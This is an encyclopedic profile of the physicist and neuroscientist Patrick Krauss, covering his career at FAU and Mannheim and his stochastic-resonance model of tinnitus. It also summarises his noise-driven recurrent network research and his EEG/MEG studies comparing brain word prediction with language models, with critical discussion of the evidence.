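# Patrick Krauss: physicist and neuroscientist at FAU Erlangen-Nürnberg

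## Training, posts and collaborators

Patrick Krauss (also spelled Krauß) is a German physicist and neuroscientist at Friedrich-Alexander-Universität Erlangen-Nürnberg (FAU). He heads the Cognitive Computational Neuroscience Group (CCN Group) there and studies brains and artificial neural networks with the same methods. Most of his papers are about hearing and its disorders, the dynamics of neural networks, or language in brains and machines. He has also written and lectured on whether a machine could be conscious.

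Krauss has two physics degrees, and his wide-ranging work draws on physics mostly for its methods. On his website, *Speech, Language and Cognition in Brains, Minds and Machines*, he lists among his interests the study of neural networks with tools from theoretical physics, such as information theory, chaos theory and random matrix theory. He also lists the study of artificial networks with the methods of neuroscience. Physicists have long worked with systems like brains and artificial networks, which consist of many simple, densely connected parts and whose overall behaviour can't be inferred from any one part.

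Krauss came to neuroscience through hearing research. He brought to it the idea of stochastic resonance, in which a moderate amount of noise lets a detector pick up a signal that would otherwise be too weak. The German Research Foundation (DFG), in its summary of one of his grants, says the effect can occur in any sensor with a threshold, whether the noise is acoustic or comes from spontaneously firing nerve cells. According to his list of *Talks and presentations*, he spoke about cell colonies in 2013, the detection of small signals in sensory systems in 2015, and by 2019 language processing and "the mind in the machine". In January 2025 he, Achim Schilling and Claus Metzner published an essay in *Physik Journal*, a German physics magazine. Its subtitle, given in his list of *Popular Science Articles*, describes a route from physics through brain research to artificial intelligence and back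 again.

The terms "artificial neural network" and "recurrent neural network" appear throughout his work. An artificial neural network is a set of simple computing units. Each unit adds up numbers from other units, weighted by the strength of the connections, and passes on a result. Training adjusts those strengths until the output fits a set of examples. In the simplest designs, activity runs one way, from input to output. In a recurrent neural network, the units feed back into one another, so past inputs affect present activity and the network can stay active without input.

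A language model is a neural network that learns to predict the next word or a missing word in text. The models behind ChatGPT predict the next word, while BERT, an older Google model that appears in many of Krauss's papers, fills in gaps. His group compares such models with people by recording the brain's electric and magnetic fields from outside the head, using electroencephalography (EEG) and magnetoencephalography (MEG). Both methods time brain activity to within milliseconds, which is fast enough to follow single words in running speech, but they locate its source far less precisely.

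### From physics to linguistics

Krauss earned his bachelor's degree in physics at FAU in 2011 and his master's there in 2013, according to his *CV*. The publication list on his FAU staff page, *Dr. rer. nat. Patrick Krauß*, begins with a 2011 paper on pore sizes in random networks of lines, written with the biophysicists Claus Metzner and Ben Fabry. In 2012 he was first author of a paper on a method for extracting the skeleton of a fibre network from stacks of microscope images, with no parameters for the user to tune. A third paper, from 2013, is about estimating pore sizes in networks of biological fibres from data that favour some directions over others.

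Krauss next worked on cell colonies. At a conference in Brighton in 2013, he presented a model that treated cells as multiplying particles that attract each other at a distance and repel each other close up, as simple atoms do in physicists' models. A joint paper on how pressure drives the growth of flat colonies appeared in 2018, long after he had moved on. The cell research also involved Metzner, who later worked with him on neural networks. Both projects dealt with the same kind of question, which is how large numbers of randomly arranged parts behave together.

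In October 2013 Krauss joined the Neuroscience Lab in experimental otolaryngology, the research side of the ear, nose and throat department at University Hospital Erlangen. He did his doctoral work there until September 2017 and received his doctorate from FAU's Department of Biology in 2018. He lists his doctoral grade, summa cum laude, among his awards. His thesis was *Stochastic resonance as a putative cause of subjective tinnitus*. Tinnitus is hearing a sound, often a tone, that has no outside source.

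The German National Library's entry for the thesis doesn't list a supervisor. The most likely candidate is the hearing researcher Holger Schulze. *Stochastic resonance controlled upregulation of internal noise after hearing loss* (Krauss, Tziridis and colleagues, 2016) proposed the idea that the thesis takes up, and Schulze was its corresponding author. This is an inference from the author list and could be wrong.

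He stayed in the same laboratory as a postdoctoral researcher until March 2020, and began teaching linguistics in the summer term of 2019. Throughout 2020 he was a visiting researcher at the University of Groningen in the Netherlands. His CV lists that stay at a Cognitive Neuroscience Center, while *The Stochastic Resonance model of auditory perception* (Schilling, Tziridis and colleagues, 2020) gives his Groningen address as the ear, nose and throat department of the university's medical centre. He had given a seminar in that department the year before, so both addresses may well refer to the same visit.

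In April 2020 he became a principal investigator at the Neuroscience Lab. A DFG grant on tinnitus funded his temporary position, known in German as an *eigene Stelle* (a post of one's own). The same month, FAU's *Causes of tinnitus* (2020) introduced him as leader of the team behind a new computer model of the condition.

Krauss completed his Habilitation in linguistics in 2023, at the Department of English Linguistics. The Habilitation is a German qualification, taken after the doctorate, that entitles a scholar to teach independently at a university and to use the title PD (*Privatdozent*), but it does not bring a professorship. Krauss's physics degrees, doctorate in neuroscience and Habilitation come from three different departments of the same university.

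His courses span the same fields. Under *Teaching* he lists exercise classes in physics for engineers (2012 and 2013), neurophysiology for medical students (2018), several years of basic linguistics, and a lecture course for engineers, "Cognitive Neuroscience for Artificial Intelligence Developers". His lecture course on computational visual perception won a best-lecture award at FAU for the winter semester of 2022/23.

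### The CCN Group and the post in Mannheim

Krauss dates his leadership of the CCN Group from April 2020, but the name may be older than the group, because he has held a colloquium on cognitive computational neuroscience every semester since summer 2015, when he was still a doctoral student. The group's place in the university has also changed. In March 2020, Schilling and colleagues placed it at the Chair of English Philology and Linguistics, as did a paper on machine consciousness that Krauss wrote that year with the computer scientist Andreas Maier. Krauss's CV places the group at the Pattern Recognition Lab, in the Faculty of Engineering, from April 2020. It was publicly listed there by September 2024, when the Bernstein Network's *FAU researchers gain major insights into how our brains work* (2024) gave its location as the Chair of Computer Science 5, the lab's formal name.

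A clear move from one faculty to the other is hard to identify. FAU's research database entry, *PD Dr. habil. Patrick Krauß*, still lists him simultaneously under pattern recognition, English linguistics and the ear, nose and throat department, so the group may have belonged to more than one department. The FAU Pattern Recognition Lab's one-sentence description in *Cognitive Computational Neuroscience* is that the group studies and models the human brain with the help of faster computers and newer machine learning theory.

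The records disagree about Krauss's present role. His CV gives February 2023 as the end of his leadership of the group and of both his lectureships, but his own teaching list continues to the winter term of 2024/25. The date could mark the end of a contract, and is poor evidence that he stopped doing the work. In *Language processing Human brain and AI both work with predictions* (June 2026), FAU named him as head of the group at the Pattern Recognition Lab.

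By then he also had a role at the Mannheim Center for Neuromodulation and Neuroprosthetics (MCNN), which opened in mid-2025. The centre treats movement disorders and chronic pain, largely by electrically stimulating the brain or spinal cord. It is led by the neuromodulation specialist Thomas Kinfe. University Medical Center Mannheim (2026) describes it as a joint project with the city's Central Institute of Mental Health and a clinic in nearby Ludwigshafen. A press release of 12 May 2026, which the regional health-industry portal Gesundheitsindustrie BW carried as *Neueste Technologie zur Behandlung chronischer Schmerzen mittels Neuromodulation an der UMM*, names Krauss as head of "Physics and Cognition", one of the centre's four areas.

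The two statements are only weeks apart, so he probably held both positions in mid-2026. It is less clear which is the main one. His undated profile on the publisher Frontiers' researcher network, Frontiers Loop's *Patrick Krauss*, lists Heidelberg University's Medical Faculty Mannheim as his primary affiliation and FAU as his second. In August 2026, University Medical Center Mannheim's *MCNN reports strong first-half results in 2026* (2026) listed two new papers on spinal cord stimulation for chronic pain with Krauss among the authors. Pain patients are a new subject for him, which suggests that the Mannheim post is more than nominal.

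### Collaborators

Achim Schilling is Krauss's closest colleague. The Bernstein Network, an association of computational neuroscientists, describes the pair as "two physicists and neuroscientists". Their careers have run nearly in parallel, and in 2016 both listed the same two affiliations, experimental otolaryngology and FAU's Biophysics Group. An older Frontiers Loop profile of Schilling also lists a postdoctoral post at a sensory neuroscience institute in Marseille. Like Krauss, he now holds the title PD, and he leads the MCNN's area for neuro-AI and brain-computer interfaces, which translate brain activity into commands for a machine. Schilling contributes much of the measurement work, and was first author of papers on testing rodents for tinnitus, estimating hearing thresholds from nerve signals and analysing brain activity while people listen to natural speech. He has co-authored most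 of what Krauss has published since 2016, often as first or last author, so it is hard to credit either man alone with the joint work.

Claus Metzner has worked with Krauss the longest, since their research on fibre networks in 2011. He is a physicist who contributes theory, and the 2016 tinnitus paper lists him in the Biophysics Group of FAU's Department of Physics. In Krauss's list of *Publications*, Metzner is first author of several papers on recurrent networks, including studies of how information enters them and how to maximise its flow. He also led a study that treats EEG recordings of sleep as a random walk, a path in which each step is random. Sleep is a secondary but regular topic for Krauss and his collaborators, who have published papers on telling sleep stages apart with neural networks and on measuring sleep depth without such networks.

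The computer scientist Andreas Maier heads the Pattern Recognition Lab. Krauss spoke in the lab's deep learning colloquium in 2017, on the question "Could a neuroscientist understand a microprocessor?", and the two first published together in 2020, in the paper on machine consciousness. Maier works on machine learning, especially for medical images. In 2022 he and Krauss co-wrote a review with others on methods that build known physical operations into a neural network so that it doesn't have to learn them from data. Maier is also a co-author of many of the group's papers on language models, usually listed neither first nor last. He contributes both expertise and access to a computer science department with students who can build and train networks.

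Holger Schulze and Konstantin Tziridis work on hearing. Schulze is a professor in the ear, nose and throat department. His research covers the mechanisms of tinnitus, a device to treat it and the automatic analysis of sleep stages, according to FAU's *Prof. Dr. Holger Schulze*. Tziridis has led many of the experiments, including studies of Mongolian gerbils with tinnitus and a test of faint noise as a treatment for patients. *Erlanger Modell der Tinnitusentstehung* (Schulze, Schilling and colleagues, 2023) lists all four men, including Krauss, at the same hospital address. The paper appeared in September 2023, which is further evidence that Krauss's work in Erlangen continued past the February date in his CV.

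### Grants and awards

Krauss lists his funding and his role in each project under *Grants*. FAU's database gives the exact months for the later projects, and the Mannheim press release reports the most recent award.

| Dates | Funder | Subject | Krauss's part |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018–2019 | NVIDIA | Reverse-engineering neural networks | Applicant, for graphics processors |
| 2019–2020 | FAU Emerging Talents Initiative | Language in artificial networks and the brain | Scholarship holder (€15,000) |
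| 2020–2024 | DFG | Tinnitus and stochastic resonance | Sole applicant |
| 2021–2024 | DFG | Fine structure of brain activity in sleep | Co-investigator, with no share of the money |
| October 2022 – September 2027 | DFG | Research training group on grammatical constructions | Co-applicant, investigator in two projects |
| October 2023 – September 2026 | DFG | Stochastic resonance as a tinnitus therapy | Applicant with one colleague |
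| July 2024 – June 2027 | DFG | Recurrent networks under the control of adaptive noise and feedback | Sole applicant |
| 2025 | EELISA, a European university alliance | Whether AI models share human interests | Partner of Zurich University of Applied Sciences |
| Announced May 2026 | DFG | Neuro-AI: chronic pain and phantom sounds | Joint applicant with Schilling (about €600,000) |

The training group is a doctoral programme led by the linguist Ewa Dąbrowska. Its subject is constructions, learned pairings of form and meaning that some linguists consider the basic units of grammar. Krauss's two projects deal with English phrasal verbs and how the brain represents constructions. The 2024 grant is the most theoretical. It extends his work on noise, which he has studied since his doctorate, from the ear to artificial neural networks.

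Krauss co-authored papers that won three conference prizes in 2023, but he was first author of none of them. The largest prize was the best paper award at the International Joint Conference on Neural Networks, which received more than 1,800 submissions and accepted over 1,100. Richard Gerum was first author of that paper, and Krauss was third of four. The four adapted the long short-term memory unit, a standard unit of recurrent networks, to behave like a leaky integrate-and-fire neuron. This textbook model of a nerve cell sums its inputs, gradually loses charge and fires when it reaches a threshold.

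The doctoral student Nikola Kölbl was first author of the second paper, on removing artefacts from EEG recordings of speech, and Krauss was last author. Krauss lists the prize as a best paper award on his awards page, but as a best *student* paper award in his publication list and under *Press*, which fits the university hospital's headline about a doctoral student. The German sleep research society gave its poster prize to Metzner, Krauss and four colleagues for a way to read sleep depth continuously from EEG without machine learning.

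## Noise in hearing and in recurrent neural networks

### Stochastic resonance

Stochastic resonance works because random noise lifts a detector's input over the detection threshold more often when a weak signal is present than when it is absent. The detector's responses therefore carry some information about the signal.

For example, a detector might have a threshold of 1 and receive a signal of 0.8. The noise has a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution around zero, and its level is the standard deviation. The detector responds when the noise exceeds 0.2 if the signal is present, or 1 if it is absent.

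| Noise level | Chance of a response with the signal | Chance without it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| 0.5 | 0.34 | 0.02 | 0.32 |
| 5 | 0.48 | 0.42 | 0.06 |

Weak noise rarely lifts the signal over the detector's threshold, and strong noise sets the detector off almost half the time, whether or not a signal is present. The difference between the detection rate and the false alarm rate peaks at a noise level of about 0.55. Even at that level, the detector misses the signal nearly two times in three, so the benefit builds up only over many moments or many detectors.

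The best noise level depends on the signal and the threshold, and in a living ear both change. One way to find it is to maximise the mutual information between signal and response, the number of bits that the response gives about the signal. But that calculation needs the signal itself, which is what the detector is there to find. Krauss, Metzner and colleagues (2015), in *Adaptive stochastic resonance based on output autocorrelations*, proposed a substitute that needs only the detector's output, y. This is the output's autocorrelation, a measure of how closely the output at one moment matches the output a time τ later:

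C(τ) = ⟨(y(t+τ) − ȳ) · (y(t) − ȳ)⟩ / ⟨(y(t) − ȳ)²⟩

The angle brackets stand for an average over time, and ȳ is the mean output. The added noise is uncorrelated from one moment to the next, while most signals of interest are correlated. An output that resembles its own recent values therefore probably reflects the signal.

They proved this for a very simple detector, whose signal and output are always +1 or −1, each equally often. If Q is the probability that the output matches the signal, then the mutual information I and the output's autocorrelation one step later are:

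I = 1 + Q log₂ Q + (1 − Q) log₂(1 − Q)

C(1) = C_signal(1) · [1 − 4Q(1 − Q)]

At Q = 0.5 the output is random and both quantities are zero. Both grow in size as Q rises towards 1, so the same noise level is best for both. One test signal kept its value from step to step 70% of the time, giving it an autocorrelation of 0.4. A detector that got this signal right 75% of the time would have an output autocorrelation of 0.1 and a mutual information of 0.19 bits.

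The second formula doesn't work if the signal has no autocorrelation of its own, because the output then has none at any noise level and there is nothing to maximise. This is hardly a problem for speech and music. In simulations with recorded speech, sine waves, irregular signals and several types of detector, the noise levels that maximised the two measures were very similar, with a correlation of 0.97.

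### The Erlangen model of tinnitus

In 2016 Krauss and colleagues proposed that the auditory system contains a self-tuning loop of this kind and that tinnitus is its side effect. Damage to the inner ear weakens the signals to the brain, so more of them fall below threshold and the autocorrelation of the nerve activity drops. A circuit that tracks the autocorrelation then raises the internal noise until as much information as possible gets through, and some faint sounds become audible again. If the damage is permanent, the noise stays high. Over time it changes the auditory pathway, and the person hears a phantom sound.

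They simulated a single frequency channel whose sound level varied around an average of 40 decibels (dB). The best noise level recovered about 4 dB of a 20 dB hearing loss and about 6 dB of a 40 dB loss. Larger losses needed more noise. Because the simulation used noise levels worked out beforehand, it shows how much a well-tuned loop could gain, but not whether nerve cells could do the tuning.

The location of the loop is uncertain. Fibres running from the brainstem back to the inner ear could inject the noise there, but the 2016 paper cites findings that make this unlikely. Most signals from the hair cells, the ear's sound receptors, are already strong enough to make a nerve fibre fire, and cutting the returning fibres has little or no effect on hearing thresholds. Krauss and his co-authors prefer the dorsal cochlear nucleus, an early relay in the brainstem. Its spontaneous activity rises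 after damage from loud sound, but only in the regions that receive input from the damaged parts of the ear. Its wiring also resembles delay lines, which a circuit would need to compare a signal with its own past.

The nucleus also receives signals from the skin and muscles. In *Cross-Modal Stochastic Resonance as a Universal Principle to Enhance Sensory Processing*, Krauss, Tziridis and colleagues (2018) suggested that these signals are the noise. This would explain why many patients can change their tinnitus by moving the jaw.

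The model also offers an explanation for the Zwicker tone, a brief illusion in people with healthy ears. After several seconds of noise with a band of frequencies missing, listeners hear a faint tone within the gap for one to six seconds. Their hearing at neighbouring frequencies also improves during this time by up to 13 dB, according to an earlier study that Krauss and colleagues cite. They propose that the gap acts as a short hearing loss and that the loop raises the internal noise to compensate. Krauss and Tziridis tested the idea on animals in *Simulated transient hearing loss improves auditory sensitivity* (2021) and found improved hearing thresholds and behavioural signs of tinnitus. The behavioural signs are weaker evidence than the thresholds because researchers dispute how reliably any behavioural test can detect a phantom sound in an animal.

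### Hearing thresholds and a speech-recognition network

If the model is right, people with tinnitus should hear better than people with the same ear damage and no tinnitus. Krauss and colleagues tested this with the hearing tests of 39,141 patients who came to the Erlangen clinic between 2000 and 2015. The tinnitus group did hear better below 3 kilohertz (kHz), the range that matters most for speech, but it heard worse above that. The worse hearing above 3 kHz is a problem for the model, because 65.5% of the patients with tinnitus heard their phantom tone in that range, where the extra noise should be. Krauss and colleagues suggested, but only after seeing the data, that the nerve fibres surviving at high frequencies need so much noise that the resulting tinnitus drowns out the benefit.

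A more detailed analysis the next year weakened the case. Gollnast, Tziridis and colleagues (2017), in *Analysis of Audiometric Differences of Patients with and without Tinnitus*, sorted 37,661 patients from the same clinic by age and type of hearing loss. Among patients under 18, those with tinnitus heard about 5 dB better, but the comparison included only 234 ears with tinnitus against 16,946 without. Adults with conductive loss, in which the outer or middle ear blocks sound, showed no overall difference, though those with tinnitus heard better below 750 hertz (Hz) and worse at 3 to 4 kHz. Sensorineural loss, which arises in the inner ear or the auditory nerve and brain, is the kind of damage the model was built to explain. Among adults with this type of loss, those with tinnitus heard about 1 dB worse.

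Another weakness of clinic records is that people with good hearing may see a doctor because of tinnitus, while people without tinnitus usually come because of poor hearing. That alone could make the tinnitus group's hearing look better than that of the group without tinnitus.

A later treatment study avoided the problem by comparing ears within one small group of tinnitus patients. The 37 ears with tinnitus had an average hearing loss of 11.7 dB, compared with 14.2 dB in the 11 ears without it. The difference was barely statistically significant (p = 0.04), and the test overstated its significance by counting the eleven frequencies measured in each ear as separate observations.

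A gain of a few decibels seems a small benefit compared with permanent ringing in the ears, so Schilling, Gerum and colleagues (2022) asked in *Intrinsic Noise Improves Speech Recognition in a Computational Model* whether noise could help more with speech than with pure tones. Their simulated ear divided recordings of spoken words into 30 frequency bands. Each band fed one artificial nerve cell, and the cells' pulses went to a deep neural network trained to recognise 207 German words. The researchers then weakened the bands between 400 Hz and 4 kHz, where most speech information lies, and added noise to them without retraining the network.

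At every level of simulated hearing loss, accuracy rose as noise increased, peaked and then fell. In the best case, it roughly doubled. Making the cells fire more often did not help, which suggests that the noise worked through stochastic resonance and not by restoring activity. The noise restored some of the lost pulses but also produced false ones. Schilling and colleagues set the noise levels themselves, so this model, too, shows that a useful level exists but not that a brain could find it.

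### Faint noise as a treatment

The model suggests treating tinnitus with faint external noise. If the brain produces noise to make up for missing input, external noise might serve the same purpose, and the internal noise could subside. Ordinary tinnitus maskers instead cover the phantom sound with a louder one.

In the pilot study *Reduktion der Tinnituslautstärke* (Schilling, Krauss and colleagues, 2020), 22 patients listened to noises fitted to their hearing tests and the pitch of their tinnitus. They heard each noise for 40 seconds and then rated the change on a five-point scale. Sixteen reported softer tinnitus with at least one noise. Eight of them also reported masking, mostly with the loud noises. The six who got no relief had more hearing loss than the others, on average 31 dB against 18 dB. One author worked for a hearing-aid manufacturer.

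In a 2022 follow-up, *Spectrally Matched Near-Threshold Noise for Subjective Tinnitus Loudness Attenuation*, Tziridis, Brunner and colleagues used fainter noises in finer steps. Of 24 patients with little or no hearing loss, 21 counted as responders, and six of them said their tinnitus vanished while a noise was playing. The best noises were centred about half an octave below the tinnitus pitch. None of the responders reported masking, which fits the theory. The relief ended when the noise stopped.

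The figure of 21 responders out of 24 patients overstates the result, because a patient needed to answer "somewhat softer" to only one of 35 noises to count as a responder. If patients gave that answer by chance one time in twenty, about 83% of them would qualify. All the responders gave more than one positive answer, but about half of all patients would also do so by chance at that rate. For all but two of the noises, the responders' median answer was "no change".

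Silence was the only control in both studies. No patient reported any change during it, but people can tell silence from noise, so this does little to rule out a placebo effect. The noises also came in a fixed order, and there was no control group. The treatment is promising, but Tziridis and colleagues themselves call for a randomised, placebo-controlled trial.

### Rival accounts and the paper in *Brain*

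Most other theories of tinnitus also begin with hearing loss but disagree about what the brain does next. *Tinnitus is associated with improved cognitive performance and speech perception* picks out two as the most advanced of those that start from the ear, central gain and central noise. The difference is easiest to see in a formula by Fan-Gang Zeng, a hearing researcher at the University of California, Irvine:

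s = g · I + N

Here s is the neural signal, I the input from the ear, g the gain (amplification) and N the internal noise. In central gain theories, the brain increases g, usually through homeostatic plasticity, in which neurons with too little input become more excitable until their average firing rate returns to normal. In Zeng's own 2013 theory, N rises, and Krauss's model gives a reason for that rise.

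In the first version of the tinnitus paper, from March 2016, Krauss and colleagues wrote that homeostatic models "fundamentally lack explanatory power", because it was unclear why a neuron should keep its average firing rate constant. In the milder published version, they granted that stable rates might be useful over days or weeks, but objected that amplification comes too late for a signal that never crossed the threshold, just as turning up a radio doesn't make up for a broken antenna.

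The objection holds only if the amplifier comes after the threshold. If it comes before, more gain also lifts weak signals over the threshold. In *Predictive coding and stochastic resonance as fundamental principles of auditory perception*, Schilling, Sedley and colleagues (2022) accept that the brain could raise either gain or noise, and that the two are hard to separate. More excitable neurons amplify the noise too, so they rewrite the formula as s = g · (I + N). They still favour noise, arguing that gain makes the signal more variable and therefore harder to detect. That makes noise the more efficient solution, but it doesn't show that the brain uses it.

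The same paper, which the journal *Brain* published in 2023, deals with a question that neither theory answers: why do many people with hearing loss never get tinnitus? Its authors include Zeng as well as William Sedley and Karl Friston, who had developed a competing account based on predictive coding. In that view the brain constantly predicts its input and corrects the prediction when the input differs. Bayes' theorem gives the rule:

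p(x | o) ∝ p(o | x) · p(x)

The brain forms its belief about the loudness x by combining what it expected, p(x), with how well each loudness would explain the signal o from the ear, p(o | x). The more precise (reliable) the brain takes the signal to be, the more weight it gives the signal. In a quiet room, the brain expects silence. The auditory system still has some spontaneous activity, but the brain gives it little weight and concludes that there is no sound. After a hearing loss, the brain may give the same activity more weight and conclude that there is a sound.

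Sedley and Friston didn't specify which nerve mechanism produces the activity or changes its weight. In the joint theory, stochastic resonance does both. The loop in the brainstem adds noise, gain along the pathway amplifies it, and the cortex repeatedly fails to predict it. Because of these errors, the thalamus, which relays signals to the cortex, doesn't suppress the noise, and the person consciously hears it. Two people with the same hearing loss can then differ in what they hear because their brains predict and weigh the signal differently.

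The two halves are hard to reconcile. In the 2016 model, the noise has a constant mean of zero, and the loop works by raising its variance. In the joint theory, the loop raises the noise's average amplitude and lowers its variance, because a precise signal varies little. Perhaps pooling many neurons could resolve the difference, but that is an extra assumption. Schilling and colleagues also concede that how a brain would carry out predictive coding in its networks is still an open problem.

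Work by others supports parts of the theory and shows some of its limits. *Investigating sensitivity to multi-domain prediction errors in chronic auditory phantom perception* describes an EEG experiment in which tinnitus patients heard or saw sequences that occasionally broke a pattern. Their brain responses were unusual for both senses, which favours the predictive half of the theory, since a noise loop in the auditory brainstem gives no reason to expect any change in vision. A German overview, *Tinnitus—current developments* (2024), points out that the joint theory explains the phantom sound but not the distress that comes with it, which for many patients is the real illness. *Noises on*, a review of how the brain deals with noise, accepts that random fluctuations sharpen hearing in the healthy ear, but notes that researchers generally regard *raised* internal noise as a disorder. On this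 account, Krauss's claim that the increase is useful remains a minority position.

### Recurrence resonance and reservoir computing

With Metzner, Krauss took the idea of a best noise level to recurrent networks that have no signal to detect. The strengths of the connections, or weights, largely determine what such a network does. Metzner, Schilling and colleagues (2024), in *Recurrence Resonance*, studied this in networks of five neurons. Each neuron is either on or off, so the network has 2⁵ = 32 possible states, and at each step the weighted input from the others sets the chance that a neuron is on. They measured the mutual information between one state and the next:

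I = H − D

H is the entropy, which is high when the network visits many states equally often. D is the part of H that remains unpredictable when the present state is known. I is therefore high when the network visits many states in a predictable order.

With all weights at zero, each neuron takes either of its two states with equal probability, so H and D are both 5 bits and I is zero. As the weights grow, some transitions become more likely than others, and the network settles into attractors, states or cycles of states that it tends to stay in. I rises at first. But with very strong random weights, the network can freeze in a single state, which is perfectly predictable and carries no information, so I is zero again.

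Noise can free a frozen network. It knocks the network out of one attractor and into another, and if the knocks are rare enough, the network's behaviour stays predictable in between. I climbs to a peak and then falls as the noise takes over. Metzner and Krauss's group call this recurrence resonance. With weak weights it doesn't occur, because such a network already wanders freely and noise only makes it less predictable. The effect is clearest in networks with several stable attractors:

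| Five-neuron network | I without noise (bits) | Highest I (bits) | Noise level at the peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each neuron connected only to itself | about 1 | 4.5 | 4 |
| Hopfield network, storing two patterns | 0 | 1.3 | 23 |
| One incoming and one outgoing connection per neuron | 3 | 4.9 | 7 |

The last network has four cycles of eight states each. Without noise, it stays in one cycle, which gives log₂ 8 = 3 bits. At the best noise level, it visits all four cycles and comes close to the maximum of 5 bits.

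The effect depends on how long the network runs. In a network of three neurons, it was clear over 5,000 steps but gone in runs of more than 10,000, because by then the network had visited all its attractors without the help of noise. A large network could never do that in any realistic time, so noise might matter more there, but measuring I for the whole network also becomes impossible. In a network of 15 neurons, Metzner and colleagues found a peak only in subgroups of about six to eight. A network that runs through all its states in a fixed order has the maximum mutual information but computes nothing, so a high value doesn't imply useful computation.

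Short bursts of noise may be more practical than constant noise. Ten steps of strong noise could move the five-neuron network from one cycle to another, after which it ran without noise. The group speculates that a brain could search for movement patterns this way, trying one attractor after another until one works.

The obvious technical use is in reservoir computing. Zhang and Vargas (2023), in *A Survey on Reservoir Computing and its Interdisciplinary Applications*, describe a reservoir as a recurrent network with fixed random connections. It turns a simple input into a complicated pattern of activity, and training adjusts only a simple readout of that pattern. The network's weights must therefore give suitable dynamics from the start. A common rule is to set them at the "edge of chaos", the border between regular and chaotic activity, but *Statistics for Differential Topological Properties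 between Data Sets* (2024) notes that this rule does not hold universally.

A reservoir of a hundred neurons has more than 10³⁰ possible states and will visit only a tiny fraction of them. Metzner and colleagues suggest that noise bursts could move the reservoir between groups of attractors until it reaches a useful one. The networks in their 2024 experiments had no input or task, so the experiments could not test whether this improves a reservoir's performance.

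## Language in the brain and in language models

Linguists have long disagreed about how much grammar people are born with. In Noam Chomsky's theory of universal grammar, children inherit a language faculty that already distinguishes, for example, nouns from verbs. One of the main arguments for this theory is that children hear too little language to work out the rules for themselves. Cognitive linguists think that children learn grammar from use, by noticing patterns in what people say and gradually generalising from them.

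Krauss, who completed his Habilitation in linguistics, favours the cognitive linguists' view. His main reason is that language models pick up grammar while learning to predict words, so children might learn it in much the same way if the brain also predicts words. Krauss's group looks for evidence of such prediction in brain recordings of people listening to audiobooks. The argument also depends on prediction being enough to produce grammar, which the group studies in artificial neural networks.

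### The audiobook method

Many language experiments use single words or specially written sentences. This gives researchers control, but the results don't always carry over to ordinary speech. Krauss, Schilling and colleagues have therefore recorded people listening to continuous stories. *Publications* lists a first paper on the method (2020) and a paper on collocations (2022), which are words that often occur together.

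Software aligns the audiobook with its text and finds when each word begins. Another program labels each word's part of speech. The researchers then cut the EEG and MEG recordings into segments, from one second before each word to two seconds after it, and average the segments for all words of one kind. The response to a single word is tiny compared with the brain's other activity, but averaging over hundreds of words cancels most of that other activity. The researchers can use one recording for many studies, because they can decide afterwards which words to compare.

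The drawback of an audiobook is that its words follow one another without a pause. In a classic experiment, researchers subtract a baseline, the activity recorded in the silence before a word, but in an audiobook the second before a noun is full of other words. In *Prediction, syntax and semantic grounding in the brain and large language models*, Kölbl, Rampp and colleagues (2026) therefore use the baseline only to put the segments on a common scale. They also split their 29 listeners into a group of 19 for exploring the data and a group of 10 for checking the results. The average responses of the two groups were very similar.

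### The 2026 study of word prediction

The same 29 people took part in the group's best-known language study. Kölbl, Tziridis and colleagues (2025) first released it as a preprint, *The Predictive Brain*, and the journal *NeuroImage* published it online on 30 April 2026. The listeners were native German speakers with an average age of 22.8, and 15 were women. They heard about 50 minutes of the science fiction audiobook *Vakuum* by Phillip P. Peterson and answered questions after each chapter. The researchers recorded 64-channel EEG and 248-channel MEG simultaneously.

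The researchers measured how predictable each noun was by hiding it from a German version of BERT and recording the probability that BERT gave to the missing word. Of the 1,376 nouns, 194 had a probability above 0.5. The researchers compared these with 194 nouns drawn at random from the less predictable ones.

They were mainly interested in the N400, a negative voltage in the EEG that peaks about 400 milliseconds after a word. *Strong Prediction* traces its discovery to an experiment in which some sentences ended sensibly, such as "He takes his coffee with cream and sugar", and others made no sense. The N400 is larger when a word fits its context badly.

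In the audiobook study, the less predictable nouns produced a larger N400 in the EEG, between 300 and 450 ms after the word began. The MEG showed a similar difference later, between 500 and 650 ms, and also a difference between 350 and 250 ms before the word began. The EEG showed no significant difference before the word began. When the researchers repeated the comparison with two new random draws of less predictable nouns, both MEG differences appeared each time, but the EEG difference was significant in only one draw.

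They then sorted all the nouns by predictability into ten groups of about 137 and compared each group's predictability with its average brain response:

| Recording | Time relative to the start of the word | r² | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| MEG | 350 to 250 ms before | 0.46 | 0.03 |
| EEG | 100 to 0 ms before | 0.47 | 0.03 |
| EEG | 300 to 450 ms after | 0.79 | 0.0006 |
| MEG | 500 to 650 ms after | 0.75 | 0.0013 |

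Here r² is the share of the variation among the ten averages that predictability explains. Activity was stronger before more predictable nouns, and the response after them was weaker.

These correlations overstate the relationship for individual words, because averaging over 137 nouns removes most of the variation between words. If that variation behaves like independent noise, an r² of less than 0.03 for single nouns could give 0.79 for the ten groups. The study therefore shows a regular but possibly small effect of predictability.

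### Whether the study proves prediction

FAU announced in a press release that the researchers had "proven" that the brain predicts the probability of word sequences, and quoted Krauss as saying that the results "allowed us to prove that the brain actively predicts language". The study's design can't support a claim that strong.

The most reliable result is the weaker response after a predictable word. This could mean that the brain predicted the word, or that it found the word easy to fit into the sentence once it appeared. Predictable nouns also tend to be common words, which are easier to process in any context, and the study did not separate the effect of predictability from that of word frequency.

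Activity before the word would be more direct evidence, but these results are weaker. The researchers chose the MEG time window because they had already found a difference there in the same data, so the correlation isn't an independent test. They had found no difference in the EEG but still analysed the last 100 ms before the word. Both windows also lie within the second that served as the baseline, so the measured activity depends on what happened in the rest of that second. The results also differed between the two methods. The EEG suggested more activity in left frontal and temporal areas before predictable nouns, while the MEG suggested more activity in areas for movement and touch before unpredictable ones.

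BERT is also an odd model of a listener because it predicts a missing word from the words on both sides, so its score for a noun can depend on words the listener has not yet heard. To address this, Kölbl, Tziridis and colleagues (2026) added two LLaMA models, which use only the preceding words, in the journal version and reported the same overall pattern.

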